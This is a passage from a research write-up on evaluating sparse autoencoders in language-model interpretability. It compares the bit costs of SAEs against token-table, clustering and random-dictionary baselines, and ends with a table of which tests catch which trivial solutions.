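1 − (bits for the new method) / (bits for the best baseline)

with both at the same error. The baselines should include a token table, a clustering and a random dictionary. Each gets a coded correction that brings it to the required error, and each count includes the dictionary.

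In the GPT-2 clustering experiment, this gain is small and uncertain. By the earlier bit counts at 95% of the variance, the SAE's gain over the clustering is between −10% and 12%, depending on the code for its latents.

The frozen baselines allow a similar estimate for a random dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE explained 85% of the variance and the version with a frozen decoder explained 57%. Both had 73,728 latents and 160 active per token, which takes at most

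160 × (7 + log₂ 73,728) ≈ 3,707 bits

To match the trained SAE's error, the frozen version needs a correction of up to

(2,304/2) log₂(0.43/0.15) ≈ 1,750 bits

The trained SAE's gain is then 32%. The correction assumes errors spread evenly over all dimensions, so the true gain is probably smaller. The receiver can generate the random directions from a seed and the covariance of the activations, but this hardly affects the result, because sending the trained dictionary at 7 bits per number adds only 2.4 bits per token over the 500 million training tokens.

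Task scores need the same treatment. In the probing test with five latents, the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.35, but learning the decoder accounts for only 0.05 of that. This comparison fixes the number of active latents but not the reconstruction error, so it does not show how SAEs with and without a learned decoder would compare at equal error.

Researchers mostly compare SAEs with one another. SAEBench covers reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, splitting, probing, editing and concept deletion. Bussmann and colleagues used it to compare Matryoshka SAEs with six other types of SAE, and Jin and colleagues compared C²R with four. Neither comparison includes a token table, a clustering or a random dictionary. AxBench and the chunk-averaged SAEs of Wang and colleagues include controls for individual words. Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen versions as a standard check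 for new SAEs. The same approach should work for transcoders, but they have not tried it.

### Which test catches which solution

No single test catches all the trivial solutions. In the table, "yes" means the test catches the solution. The structural constraints are nesting and the penalties on overlap. The tests of function use familiar data.

| Trivial solution | Structural constraints | Function | Withheld combinations | Gain over baselines |
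|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | Partly: only similar tokens' entries overlap | Yes: token-based substitutes do not preserve GPT-2's predictions | No: new text has the same tokens | Yes: it is a baseline |
| One latent per cluster | Partly: only neighbouring clusters overlap | Partly: centroids matched the full method on city facts but scored 39% against 80% on multiple choice | Yes, if the clusters are combinations | Yes: it is a baseline |
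| One latent per full combination or stored input | Yes, if entries share parts: similarity 0.67 for coloured shapes | No: every activation is exact | Yes: 26% of the variance explained | Yes: it is a clustering with one input per cluster |
| One latent per pair of attributes | Yes: pairs with a shared attribute have a similarity of 0.5 | No: every activation is exact | Only if we withhold whole pairs | No: it needs far fewer entries than a clustering |
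| Absorbed general feature | Yes: the three remedies cut the rate by 57–81% | No: reconstruction can be exact | No: the specific feature never occurs without the general one | No: absorption can save bits |
| Random dictionary | No: its directions are almost perpendicular | Partly: editing was worse in Gemma (0.55 against 0.72) but unclear in Llama | No: it stores no examples | Yes: it is a baseline |
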